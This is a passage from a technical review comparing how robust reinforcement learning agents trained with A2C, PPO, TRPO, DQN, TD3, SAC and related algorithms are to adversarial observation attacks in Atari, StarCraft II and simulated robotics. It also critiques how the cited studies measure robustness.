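The lexicographic agents lost at most 0.02 of clean return and gained up to 0.54 under noise. The test favoured them because they had trained with the same kind of noise, while SA-PPO is a defence against deliberate attacks. Random noise is also much weaker than an attacker who chooses when to make lava look like floor. The gains were smaller with A2C. On DynamicObstacles, for example, the return under noise rose from 0.27 to 0.43, and clean return fell from 0.91 to 0.88.

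Lower regret doesn't always make an agent better. Suppose noise swaps the two states L and R 30% of the time. An agent that always follows its observation earns 1 without noise and 0.70 with it, a regret of 0.30. An agent that follows it 90% of the time earns 0.90 and 0.66, a regret of 0.24. The second agent is more robust by this measure but earns less in both conditions. In the grid worlds, however, returns under noise rose.

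*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) addresses the reverse problem. Given a finished policy and a loss of return that the developer will accept, it calculates how far the observations can depart from the expected ones before the worst-case loss exceeds that limit. In the two-state task, if the accepted loss is at most 0.1, an agent that always follows its observation can tolerate swaps in up to 10% of decisions.

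## A2C, A3C and PPO agents under attack in Atari and StarCraft

In Pong, an agent can play perfectly both with and without a small attack, yet ordinary training produced an agent that lost every point when attacked. Some ordinary training algorithms may produce more fragile agents than others. Two studies compared PPO agents with agents trained by a simpler algorithm, one in Atari games and the other in the strategy game StarCraft II. In both, the simpler algorithm sometimes seemed to produce the more robust agent, but its agents also tended to play worse without an attack.

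### From REINFORCE to PPO

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, trace policy-gradient training of neural networks back at least to REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams proposed in 1992. For every action a that the agent took in a state s, REINFORCE looks at the return G that followed, and it changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

average of G · ∇θ log π(a|s)

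The gradient makes action a more likely, and G determines how strongly. Suppose an agent goes left and right equally often in some state, and earns 12 after going left and 15 after going right. Both returns are positive, so REINFORCE raises the probability of whichever action the agent took, and the agent comes to prefer right only because the increases for right are slightly larger. When returns vary randomly, the agent needs a lot of experience before such a small difference shows.

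A2C (advantage actor-critic) reduces this noise with a second network, the critic, which estimates the return V(s) the agent can expect from each state. A2C replaces G with the advantage, A = G − V(s). In the example, V(s) is 13.5, so going left has an advantage of −1.5 and going right an advantage of +1.5. The update now makes left less likely and right more likely.

A2C runs several copies of the game at once and updates the networks after all of them have played a few steps. A3C, the asynchronous form, has the same objective, but each copy of the game has its own copy of the networks and sends updates to a central server without waiting for the others.

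A2C is sensitive to the size of each update. An agent trains on its own experience, so too large an update can leave it with a bad policy that then collects bad experience, as *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains.

TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) limits how far the policy can move in one update. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the experience. TRPO maximises the average of ρ·A while limiting the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. This requires computationally intensive second-order calculations, and in practice TRPO limits only the average divergence over the states that the agent visited.

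PPO (proximal policy optimisation) drops the explicit limit and maximises the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A )

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Suppose c = 0.2, and the old policy chose some action with probability 0.5.

- If the action has an advantage of +2, raising its probability to 0.6 raises the objective from 2 to 2.4. Raising it further gains nothing.
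- If the action has an advantage of −2, lowering its probability to 0.4 raises the objective from −2 to −1.6. Lowering it further gains nothing.
- If an update has gone the wrong way and cut the probability of the good action to 0.25, the minimum picks the unclipped value (1 instead of 1.6), so training can still push the probability back up.

Because clipping discourages large policy changes, PPO can make several updates from the same batch of experience, while A2C makes only one. Two trained agents for the game Qbert illustrate this difference. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used reinforcement learning library, provides their settings and scores in *A2C Agent playing QbertNoFrameskip-v4* and *PPO Agent playing QbertNoFrameskip-v4*.

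| | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the game | 16 | 8 |
| Steps per copy in each batch | 5 | 128 |
| Steps in each batch | 80 | 1,024 |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 16 |
| Times each step is used | 1 | 4 |
| Total steps of training | 10 million | 10 million |
| Mean clean score | 3,753 | 15,543 |

A2C makes about 125,000 updates during training, and PPO makes about 156,000. The data used in each update differs more, since PPO averages over 256 steps at a time, compared with 80 for A2C, and uses each step four times.

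### A2C as a special case of PPO

PPO's objective looks very different from A2C's, but Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022), in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, show that the two can coincide. Before the first update on a batch, the new policy is still the old one, so ρ is exactly 1 for every action and there is nothing to clip. The gradient of ρ is then the gradient of the new probability divided by that same probability, which is the gradient of its logarithm. PPO's first update therefore follows

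average of A · ∇θ log π(a|s)

and this is A2C's update. If PPO makes only one update per batch, using the whole batch, clipping never comes into play.

Standard PPO also uses a different optimiser from standard A2C and collects longer stretches of play. It estimates advantages by blending observed rewards with the critic's predictions, rescales the advantages, and clips the critic's loss as well as the policy's. When Huang and colleagues matched all of these settings to A2C's and trained both algorithms for 3,000 steps on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, the two trained networks were identical.

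Huang and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of A2C with PPO therefore compared two groups of settings for one algorithm. If PPO agents are more fragile, any of these settings could be responsible. An experimenter could start from A2C's settings, change one at a time, and attack the agent after each change, but neither the Atari nor the StarCraft study did this.

### The details behind PPO's lead over TRPO

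Engstrom and colleagues found a similar problem in comparisons of PPO with TRPO. The standard implementation of PPO contained nine additions that the original PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. Some rescale the rewards or observations, others change the networks' initial weights, and one gradually lowers the learning rate. TRPO implementations lacked these additions, although most would work with any policy-gradient algorithm.

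To separate the effects of these details from those of the algorithms, the researchers trained simulated robots with and without the details. Each figure is an average over at least 80 agents.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

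On Hopper, the additions raised the return by 371 points for PPO and 423 for TRPO, while switching from TRPO to PPO raised it by at most 99. On Humanoid, TRPO with the additions beat standard PPO by 224 points. Comparing only standard PPO with plain TRPO would have made PPO's clipping appear responsible for gains that came mostly from the additions.

Clipping may not be necessary. Engstrom and colleagues removed it, searched for the best combination of additions, and got returns of 2,867, 2,371 and 831 on the three robots. These beat PPO with clipping and no additions on all three, and slightly beat standard PPO on Humanoid. Clipping also doesn't strictly keep ρ in its range, because the first update on each batch is unclipped and can move the policy too far. On Humanoid, they found that the largest values of ρ regularly exceeded the limit.

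These experiments measured only reward, but some of the additions could also affect robustness. One of them rescales each observed value to have a standard deviation of 1. If a sensor reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, an attacker who shifts the raw reading by 0.05 moves the network's input by 0.5, ten times as far as without rescaling. The effect on the network's output also depends on its learned weights, but two agents with the same algorithm and different rescaling may not be equally robust.

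These algorithms are therefore hard to rank by complexity. PPO has more settings than A2C and uses its data more often, but its updates are much simpler than TRPO's. A3C adds asynchronous updates to A2C without changing the objective. When OpenAI compares A2C with ACKTR, which like TRPO uses trust regions, it considers separately how many steps of experience an algorithm needs and how much arithmetic it performs. An algorithm can do better on one and worse on the other. Calling PPO more complex than A2C fairly describes what PPO adds, but it doesn't identify a single property that could make agents fragile.

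### Nine Atari games under constant and random attack

*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, by Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, tested A2C and PPO agents on nine Atari games, including Pong, Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders. The agents came from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection. Without interference, PPO scores higher than A2C on every Atari game in the collection's benchmark.

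In the first test, each agent played 100 games, and an attacker using FGSM began to alter the frames halfway through. The agent also played 100 games with the same random seeds and no attack. These games are deterministic once the seed is fixed, so the attack must have caused any difference between the two series. Fujimoto and colleagues added up the differences and ranked the algorithm with the smaller total loss as more robust.

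Under this constant attack, PPO generally did as badly as A2C or worse. The gap was especially wide on Qbert and Space Invaders with the largest perturbation budgets. On Asteroids and Road Runner, A2C's returns did not fall and may have risen slightly. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that these A2C agents are more robust to constant attack than the PPO agents, and saw signs that PPO had overfitted to some of the games.

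In the second test, the attacker altered frames only at random moments. Fujimoto and colleagues fitted a trend to each agent's scores and extended it over the next 100 episodes, with an interval meant to contain 99% of future scores. This time PPO's forecast scores were higher than A2C's. The intervals were clearly separate on Pong, at least under the weaker attack, but overlapped on the other games.

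The reversal probably happens because PPO agents recover between attacks and go back to scoring more. For the Qbert agents, even if PPO scored nothing during attacks and A2C lost nothing, PPO would still score higher overall unless attacks took up more than about three quarters of the time. This assumes that an attack affects the score only while it lasts. In a real game the effects can last longer, for example when the player loses a life.

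Overlapping intervals are also weak evidence that two agents are equally good. Suppose one agent averages 100 points and another 150, both with a standard deviation of 20 from game to game. Their 99% intervals for a single game are about 48 to 152 and 98 to 202, which overlap. But 100 games each would be enough to estimate both averages to within a few points and show clearly that the second is higher. Fujimoto and colleagues describe PPO's advantage under random attacks as not significant outside Pong, which may understate it.

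### Points lost, pixel scale and training runs

The ranking under constant attack depends on how Fujimoto and colleagues measured robustness. They used total points lost, which differs from both attacked return and relative robustness, and which favours agents that score less without an attack. The A2C agent for Qbert averages about 3,750 points per game, so it can't lose more than that. The PPO agent averages about 15,540, so it would have to keep at least 76% of its score to lose no more than 3,750 points.

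| Qbert agent (attacked scores invented) | Clean score | Attacked score | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 3,750 | 750 | 3,000 | 20% |
| PPO | 15,540 | 7,770 | 7,770 | 50% |

In this example, PPO scores ten times as much as A2C under attack and keeps a larger share of its clean score, yet it would count as less robust because it loses more points. The real attacked scores may be very different. But when an attack ruins an agent's play on Qbert, a better player should lose more points, whichever algorithm trained it.

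The size of the attack is also uncertain. The agents' scores departed clearly from normal once the budget reached 0.5, but the paper doesn't give the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is half the full range of brightness. The agents would then have withstood attacks hundreds of times stronger than the budget of 0.001 that often halved returns in the earlier Atari experiments by Huang, Papernot and colleagues. The study would also be measuring how agents cope with heavy visible noise, and its results would be weak evidence about small adversarial changes. If the values run from 0 to 255, 0.5 is half a brightness step, or about 0.002 on the 0-to-1 scale, which fits the earlier results better.

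The small number of trained agents is a bigger limitation. Fujimoto and colleagues used ten random seeds, but only to vary ten rounds of play by agents that had already been trained. The collection appears to hold one trained agent for each combination of algorithm and game. For example, Stable-Baselines3's *a2c-BeamRiderNoFrameskip-v4* contains a single saved model. Playing more rounds would measure that agent's behavior more precisely, but wouldn't show whether an A2C agent trained from a different random start would behave the same way.

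The comparison has nine pairs of agents, one for each game. If the two algorithms were equally robust and each had an even chance of doing better in any game, one of them would still win at least seven of the nine games about 18% of the time, so even a result that lopsided would be weak evidence that the algorithms differ in robustness.

Scores on these games can vary greatly with the training run and settings. SLM Lab's *Atari Benchmark* gives clean scores from early 2026 for agents trained with another software library, averaged over four training runs per algorithm and game. These agents also trained for 10 million frames, but on a version of the games that usually produces lower scores.

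| Game | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 12,619 | 15,460 |
| Asteroids | 2,106 | 1,578 |
| Beam Rider | 2,767 | 2,762 |
| Space Invaders | 784 | 892 |
| Road Runner | 29,810 | 37,981 |
| Pong | 10.2 | 16.7 |

The A2C agent that Fujimoto and colleagues attacked was a weak Qbert player. In SLM Lab's 2019 *Discrete Environment Benchmark*, A2C agents scored more than three times as much, and one version of A2C beat PPO by 13,590 to 13,460. PPO's fourfold lead in the attacked pair is therefore not typical of the two algorithms. Qbert was also one of the two games where PPO's extra losses were largest.

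A weak A2C agent can't explain all the results, since some of the other A2C agents played well. Stable-Baselines3's *A2C Agent playing PongNoFrameskip-v4* reports a clean score of 17.1 out of a possible 21. But Pong was also the game on which PPO was clearly better under random attacks. Repeating the study with A2C agents as good as SLM Lab's would show whether the difference on Qbert remains when both agents play well.

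### An A3C agent that resisted attack in StarCraft II

Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, tested directly whether a difference in training quality can look like a difference between algorithms. Their agents command one side in StarCraft II battles. In the TigerClaw scenario, the agent has to cross a dry riverbed and attack, while in the NTC scenario it has to defend. The agent sees a 256-by-256-pixel image of the map and 287 other numbers, such as the health and position of units. It gains points for destroying enemy units and, in TigerClaw, for crossing the riverbed, and it loses points when its own units are destroyed.

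The agents trained for about 40 million steps with PPO and about 100 million with A3C. An attacker then altered their observations using FGSM, and the reward was recorded over 100 episodes at each of several perturbation budgets. In most cases, even budgets of 0.05 and 0.08 sharply lowered the median reward, and further increases in the budget lowered it by less and less.

The exception was the A3C agent in TigerClaw. Even at budgets above 0.1, the attack lowered its reward much less than in the other cases. A3C does not always produce robust agents, though, since the A3C agent in NTC was as easy to disrupt as the PPO agents. The TigerClaw agent was also unusual in earning far less than the PPO agent without any attack, despite having trained for two and a half times as many steps.

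To find out whether the algorithm or the low skill was responsible, Dabholkar and colleagues stopped training a new PPO agent after 1 million steps, when its clean reward was about the same as the A3C agent's. Under attack, its reward followed much the same course as the A3C agent's, unlike that of the more skilled PPO agent. Dabholkar and colleagues therefore suggest that an attack's effect depends on how well the agent is trained, and much less on the algorithm.

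### Why a poorly trained agent may be hard to fool

An attack on observations can only work if the agent's actions depend on what it observes. Dabholkar and colleagues compared the actions each agent chose from true and altered observations over five episodes. For the A3C agent, the two sets of actions overlapped almost completely, and for the early-stopped PPO agent they differed only slightly. The fully trained PPO agent often switched to other actions, including some that sent its units to parts of the map with no enemies.

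They then took one observation and made 10,000 random changes to it within a budget of 0.1. For each change, they computed a loss that is close to zero when the agent still strongly favours its original action. The loss was near zero far more often for the A3C agent and the early-stopped PPO agent than for the fully trained PPO agent. Dabholkar and colleagues describe these responses as flat, meaning that nearly every observation within the perturbation budget leads to the same choice.

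For the other agents, small changes to the map image caused most of the damage, as one might expect from an image with 65,536 pixels, but the A3C agent in TigerClaw seemed to depend more on the 287 other numbers. If it had learned to make little use of the map, most of the attack would have changed input it largely ignored. Dabholkar and colleagues caution that the agent is too poorly trained to support firm conclusions about this.

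The evidence for flatness has two gaps. First, random changes are a weak test because their effects mostly cancel, while the effects of an attacker's changes add up. An agent can therefore have a flat response to random noise and still be easy to fool.

Second, the attack may have failed. A loss near zero means that the agent is almost certain of its choice, and Croce and Hein showed that very confident image classifiers can leave a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. Dabholkar and colleagues used only FGSM, which they preferred to PGD because it needs less computation. A stronger attack, or one with a loss whose gradient doesn't vanish when the agent is confident, might have changed the actions of the poorly trained agents as well.

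The study also tests few agents. Only one PPO agent was stopped early, and A3C looked robust in only one scenario. A fuller test would save copies of the same agents throughout training and attack each copy to see whether resistance fades steadily as skill grows. It would also train the A3C agent in TigerClaw until it performed as well as the fully trained PPO agent. If training quality explains the A3C agent's robustness, the agent should then become fragile.

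### A trade-off or an effect of the measure

If agents do become easier to disrupt as they learn, that is a kind of cross-model trade-off, which appears when comparing better and worse agents trained with the same algorithm. Some of this trade-off may come only from how researchers measure robustness. Suppose an agent that ignores its observations earns 100 points in a game, all points above 100 come from reacting well to observations, and an attack removes 80% of these extra points however skilled the agent is.

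| Agent | Clean return | Attacked return | Share of return kept | Share of extra points kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its observations | 100 | 100 | 100% | – |
| Partly trained | 150 | 110 | 73% | 20% |
| Fully trained | 1,000 | 280 | 28% | 20% |

Relative robustness falls from 73% to 28% as training continues, even though the attack is equally effective against both trained agents and the better agent earns more under attack. Most of the partly trained agent's return was never at risk, because the agent would earn that much without observing the game. Subtracting this baseline from each agent's returns removes the effect, and also stops the measure from depending on where zero falls on the reward scale. Neither study reports robustness this way.

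Dabholkar and colleagues found that the attack had little effect on the A3C agent's reward in the StarCraft scenario TigerClaw. In relative robustness, however, A3C was marginally ahead of PPO at small attack budgets and behind it at large ones in both scenarios. These findings may be consistent because the first concerns absolute loss and the second relative loss, and an agent with a small clean reward can lose few points but a large share of its reward. Dabholkar and colleagues decline to rank the algorithms on this evidence.

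PPO also had the higher clean reward in both scenarios. At the larger budgets it kept a larger share of that reward, so it must also have earned more than A3C under attack, as long as rewards stayed positive. At small budgets A3C kept a marginally larger share, but probably not enough to make up for its lower clean reward, at least in TigerClaw. Choosing between these agents therefore seems to involve no trade-off, since PPO appears to be the better choice with or without an attack.

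But the measure can't explain everything, because an attacker can sometimes do more damage than wiping out what an agent has learned. False observations can make a skilled agent choose harmful actions and score lower than an agent that ignores its observations. The worst attack on Li and colleagues' undefended HalfCheetah agent pushed its return below zero, and an agent standing still would probably have done better. In such cases the attacker uses the agent's skill against it, and a less skilled agent can come out ahead in attacked return too. The flat responses in StarCraft are also a real difference between the policies under any measure.

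Even then, the loss can be avoided. Li and colleagues' robustly trained Pong agent used the screen well enough to win every point and still resisted a small attack. A poorly trained agent may also be hard to fool, because it has learned to use little of what it sees. Stopping training early is a poor substitute for robust training, since it gives up skill without teaching the agent which changes to ignore.

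A fair comparison of the algorithms needs agents with similar clean returns, several training runs per algorithm, and attacks stronger than FGSM. Suitable agents shouldn't be hard to produce. Stable-Baselines3 gives results for four simulated robots, averaged over six training runs, with two kinds of random noise added to the agent's actions during training. One is drawn fresh at every step, and the other depends on the robot's state.

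| Robot | A2C, fresh noise | PPO, fresh noise | A2C, state-dependent noise | PPO, state-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,003 | 1,976 | 2,032 | 2,826 |
| Ant | 2,286 | 2,364 | 2,443 | 2,782 |
| Hopper | 1,627 | 1,567 | 1,561 | 2,512 |
| Walker2D | 577 | 1,230 | 839 | 2,019 |

With fresh noise, A2C and PPO earn about the same reward on three of the four robots. If PPO agents still lost more than A2C agents under attack on those three, skill could not explain the difference. With state-dependent noise, PPO earns more than A2C on all four, so attacking PPO agents trained with each kind of noise would show how much robustness changes with skill when the algorithm stays the same.

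## Wider comparisons of algorithms and of simpler policies

A2C looked more robust than PPO in some Atari games, but several of its agents also played worse, which could explain the difference. Another study compares the two algorithms on a task easy enough for both to master. Others compare additional algorithms, and a few change the kind of policy the agent learns.

### Five forced mistakes on CartPole

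In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns one point per step, up to 500. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, attacked three agents on this task, one trained with each of A2C, PPO and DQN. DQN agents use a deep Q-network to estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate, so DQN isn't a policy-gradient algorithm.

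The attacker is a DQN agent that learns by trial and error when to attack. When it does, it makes the agent under test take the action with the lowest estimated value, as if it had found a false observation that always works. The test therefore measures how well each agent recovers from a few wrong actions. It doesn't measure how large a change it takes to fool the agent, since the attacker has no perturbation budget in the usual sense.

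| Agent | Steps of training | Points lost to five forced actions | Points left out of 500 | Average forced actions for a near-total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 100,000 | 462.5 | 37.5 | 7.0 |
| PPO | 1,000,000 | 268.2 | 231.8 | 7.7 |
| A2C | 500,000 | 224 | 276 | 8.7 |

A2C comes first on both measures, though the differences are much smaller in the last column. Behzadan and Hsu list a maximum total reward of 500 for all three agents, but give no average clean returns. They measure each loss from 500, so if an agent averaged only 450 without interference, 50 points of its loss would not come from the attack. If all three averaged 500, absolute and relative robustness would give the same ranking, and a difference in skill couldn't explain A2C's lead. But a 44-point lead of one agent over another could easily come from chance differences in training.

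The attack may also have been weaker against A2C and PPO. For these agents, the attacker estimates the value of each action from the critic, a separate network from the one that chooses actions. CartPole has only two actions, so if the critic rates the agent's choice lower than the alternative, the attacker forces the action that the agent was going to take anyway and wastes one of its five strikes. This can't happen with DQN, where the same estimates determine both the agent's choice and the attacker's. The difference could explain part of DQN's poor result.

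### DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games

DQN also did worst in Huang and colleagues' 2017 study, which cut Atari returns with almost invisible changes to the screen. They compared it with TRPO and A3C on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using the same network architecture for all three. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starts and attacked up to three of the best. This is more careful than testing a single agent, although only one A3C agent played Seaquest well enough to be included.

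Huang and colleagues found that FGSM lowered the returns of agents trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders when the attack had an ℓ∞ budget. The study didn't rank TRPO against A3C, so it provides no evidence that TRPO's added complexity makes its agents more fragile than A3C's.

Some of DQN's weakness may come from how its agents choose actions rather than how they learn. A DQN agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, however narrow the lead, while TRPO and A3C agents pick actions at random according to learned probabilities. If an attack changes the probabilities of moving up and down from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, an agent that picks at random behaves almost as before, but one that always takes the more probable action now always moves down instead of up. Attacking A3C agents that always take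 their most probable action would show how much this matters.

The choice of algorithm also offers limited protection, because attacks transfer between algorithms. Huang and colleagues computed changes to the screen using an agent trained with one algorithm, then tested them on an agent trained with another. These attacks did less damage than attacks computed on the target agent, but in most games they still lowered the target's return significantly.

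### Five algorithms on simulated robots

The closest test of added machinery compares DDPG with TD3, because TD3 is DDPG with three additions. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a critic to estimate the value of any action in any state, and a second network to output the action that the critic rates highest. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) makes these changes:

- It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate.
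- It updates the network that chooses actions less often than the critics.
- It adds noise to the actions it uses when training the critics, so that similar actions get similar values.

Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, tested both on five simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker. They also tested PPO, TRPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), which has two critics like TD3 and rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. They used six random seeds, played 100 episodes with each, and measured the percentage change in reward.

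Their first group of attacks requires no knowledge of the network. The attacker shifts every observed value, or every action, in a fixed or random direction. Shifting values towards the opposite sign did the most damage on most robots. With a budget of 50% of the value, this halves every reading, and with 200% it reverses the sign. These crude disturbances are closer to a broken sensor than to an adversarial example. The second group uses gradients, applying FGSM and 25 steps of PGD to the observations and a similar attack to the actions.

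| Attack | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Crude changes to observations or actions | SAC and TD3 | DDPG, or TRPO if Ant is left out |
| FGSM and PGD on observations | Little difference between the others | DDPG and TD3 |
| Gradient attack on actions | Little difference between the others | SAC |

TD3's additions seem to help against crude disturbances but show no clear benefit against gradient attacks on observations. Neither result suggests that extra components make an agent more fragile. Liu and colleagues suspect that the second critic helps and that TD3's noise works like a mild form of adversarial training, but they didn't test this by removing the additions one at a time.

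Their summary nevertheless calls TD3 the most robust algorithm against both groups of attacks, probably because of how they average the results. The overall score for gradient attacks combines attacks on actions with attacks on observations, and small gradient attacks on actions raised TD3's reward by almost 100% on average, entirely because of Ant. For example, an agent that loses 60% under FGSM, loses 60% under PGD and gains 90% under the action attack has an average loss of 10%. By that score it is more robust than an agent that loses 30% each time, even though attacks on its observations do twice the damage.

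Liu and colleagues don't report clean returns, and say only that their agents' rewards were similar to published ones. This makes the percentage losses hard to interpret, particularly when an attack pushes the reward below zero. Falling to −500 is a loss of 150% for an agent that earned 1,000, but 112.5% for one that earned 4,000. If the DDPG agents were poor at controlling Ant, part of their apparent fragility could come from dividing by a small clean return.

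The results for SAC show that an agent can resist one kind of disturbance and be unusually sensitive to another. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 algorithms designed to be robust, using 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. They similarly found that the disturbance an algorithm was designed for doesn't reliably predict which disturbances it handles best.

### A weak agent with a high robustness score

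Two recent benchmarks cover PPO and SAC. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and Highway, where it drives in traffic. They attacked the observations with FGSM, PGD and JSMA; JSMA changes only the most influential values. The robustness score is the average return over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the clean return. The clean rewards in the table are the best averages over 200 episodes during training.

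| Task | Algorithm | Clean reward | Share kept, FGSM | Share kept, PGD | Share kept, JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 273.4 | 79% | 85% | 92% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 122.5 | 128% | 143% | 147% |
| LunarLander | SAC | 286.0 | 97% | 59% | 80% |
| Highway | DQN | 19.1 | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Highway | PPO | 28.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Highway | SAC | 163.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

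On LunarLander, PPO has by far the best robustness score and by far the worst clean reward. Mohan and colleagues warn that the score doesn't show genuine robustness, because the agent's performance was close to random and small disturbances sometimes helped it by chance.

The attacked PPO agent was probably much worse than its training peak of 122.5 suggests. With a defence that clips unusual observations, its average return was about −16.6 times its clean return. If the clean return were 122.5, that would be about −2,000, whereas the same defence took DQN only to about −0.45 times its clean return, or roughly −120 points. PPO's clean return was more likely close to zero, so a gain of a few points would be a large percentage. If the clean return were 20, for example, a 43% gain would be less than 9 points.

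The PPO agent for Highway scored exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations of attack and defence, including those with a defence that cut SAC's score to between 0.15 and 0.17. The simplest explanation is that the agent takes the same action whatever it observes. If so, it is robust only because it ignores the traffic. It still earned more than the DQN agent, which would make Highway a poor test of whether an agent can use its observations safely.

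The comparison with SAC is also uneven, because SAC controls continuous-action versions of the tasks and faced a weaker attacker. The attacker's budget is an ℓ∞ limit for DQN and PPO but an ℓ2 limit for SAC. LunarLander has eight observed values, and changing each by 0.05, as the ℓ∞ limit allows, gives an ℓ2 length of 0.14, nearly three times the limit for SAC. SAC still lost more to PGD than DQN did, so it would probably look worse at equal budgets.

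*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger benchmark with more than 60 tasks, in which disturbances can affect observations, actions, rewards or the environment itself. Gu, Shi and colleagues tested PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah with random noise. Both algorithms lost reward, and PPO's reward fell especially fast when the noise appeared only after training. The paper does not rank the two algorithms.

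They also tried using a language model as the attacker. It receives a description of the task and the agent's current observation and reward, then returns a false observation. On Ant, it lowered PPO's reward more than random noise from the same range did. An attacker can therefore do more damage than random noise without calculating gradients, but this result doesn't show how PPO compares with other algorithms.

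| Study | Algorithms | Tasks | Attack | Measure | Most robust | Highest clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | DQN, TRPO, A3C | Four Atari games | FGSM | Return under attack | TRPO and A3C | Shown only in plots |
| Behzadan and Hsu | DQN, A2C, PPO | CartPole | Five forced actions | Points below 500 | A2C | All listed with a maximum of 500 |
| Liu and colleagues | PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3, SAC | Five simulated robots | Crude changes | Percentage change | SAC and TD3 | Not given |
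| Liu and colleagues | The same five | The same five | FGSM and PGD | Percentage change | No clear leader | Not given |
| Gu and colleagues | PPO, SAC | HalfCheetah | Random noise | Return | No ranking | No ranking |
| Mohan and colleagues | DQN, PPO, SAC | LunarLander | FGSM, PGD, JSMA | Share of return kept | PPO, misleadingly | SAC |
| Mohan and colleagues | DQN, PPO, SAC | Highway | FGSM, PGD, JSMA | Share of return kept | Almost no difference | SAC, with different controls |

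Robustness didn't consistently rise or fall with an algorithm's complexity. A2C was more robust than the more complex PPO on CartPole, but TD3 was more robust than the simpler DDPG against crude changes. DQN's poor results on CartPole and Atari don't show whether complexity matters, because DQN belongs to a different family of algorithms and differs in other ways, such as reusing stored experience in training.

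### Smooth functions instead of deep networks

An algorithm's complexity is different from that of the policy it produces. For example, A2C and PPO often train identical networks. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, compared two ways to estimate the value of actions. One was a deep network trained with an improved version of DQN. The other was a radial-basis function, a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on different points in the space of observations.

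They tested both on CartPole and on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their main attack makes the action with the lowest estimated value more likely, whereas the attack that Huang and colleagues used makes the best action less likely. The new attack reduced the deep agents' performance more than the older one did, and the radial-basis agents were more robust.

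Pattanaik and colleagues suggest that the radial-basis function changes more smoothly than the network, and their CartPole settings fit this explanation. They scaled the observations to between 0 and 1 and gave each bump in the function a standard deviation of about 0.47, almost half the range. Moving one scaled value by 0.05 then changes a bump's height by at most about 6% of its peak. Large weights could still magnify the change, but the function has no sharp corners for an attacker to exploit. Nakkiran's simple classifiers had a different weakness. They added up many weak clues that an attacker could shift together.

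Hidden gradients can't fully explain the result, because the radial-basis agents also resisted an attack that tries random changes and keeps the most harmful one. However, this attack measures harm using the agent's own value estimates, so if those are poor, it may choose changes that do little damage. The comparison also reports each agent's reward as a share of its own reward without an attack, so it doesn't show whether the radial-basis agents played as well as the deep ones. The two kinds of agent also trained for different numbers of steps, and the deep agents used extra techniques to stabilise training.

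Even if smooth bumps are more robust, they suit only small problems. A grid with three positions along each of CartPole's four observed values needs 81 bumps. The same grid for HalfCheetah, which has 17 observed values, would need about 129 million. A deep network avoids this by learning which combinations of values matter.

### Policies that use less information

Policy complexity can also mean how much an agent's actions depend on its situation, whatever function computes them. Researchers measure this by mutual information, the average of

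log π(a|s) − log p(a)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and p(a) is how often the agent takes that action overall. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The earlier task with two equally likely states that an attacker can swap shows how this relates to robustness.

| Policy | Information used | Clean return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the observation | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
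| Follow it 75% of the time | 0.19 bits | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ignore it and toss a coin | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Using less information makes the agent more robust here, at the expense of clean return. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a similar pattern when the task itself changes. Their interest is in how people and animals learn with limited attention and memory, and no one attacks their agents. They modified SARSA, an algorithm that stores a value for every combination of state and action, by subtracting a penalty from each reward:

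penalised reward = r − β · [log π(a|s) − log p(a)]

Suppose the agent takes an action 25% of the time overall but always takes it in one particular state. With natural logarithms, the penalty in that state is about 1.4β. When β = 1, always taking that action there is worthwhile only if it earns about 1.4 points more than the agent's usual mix of actions.

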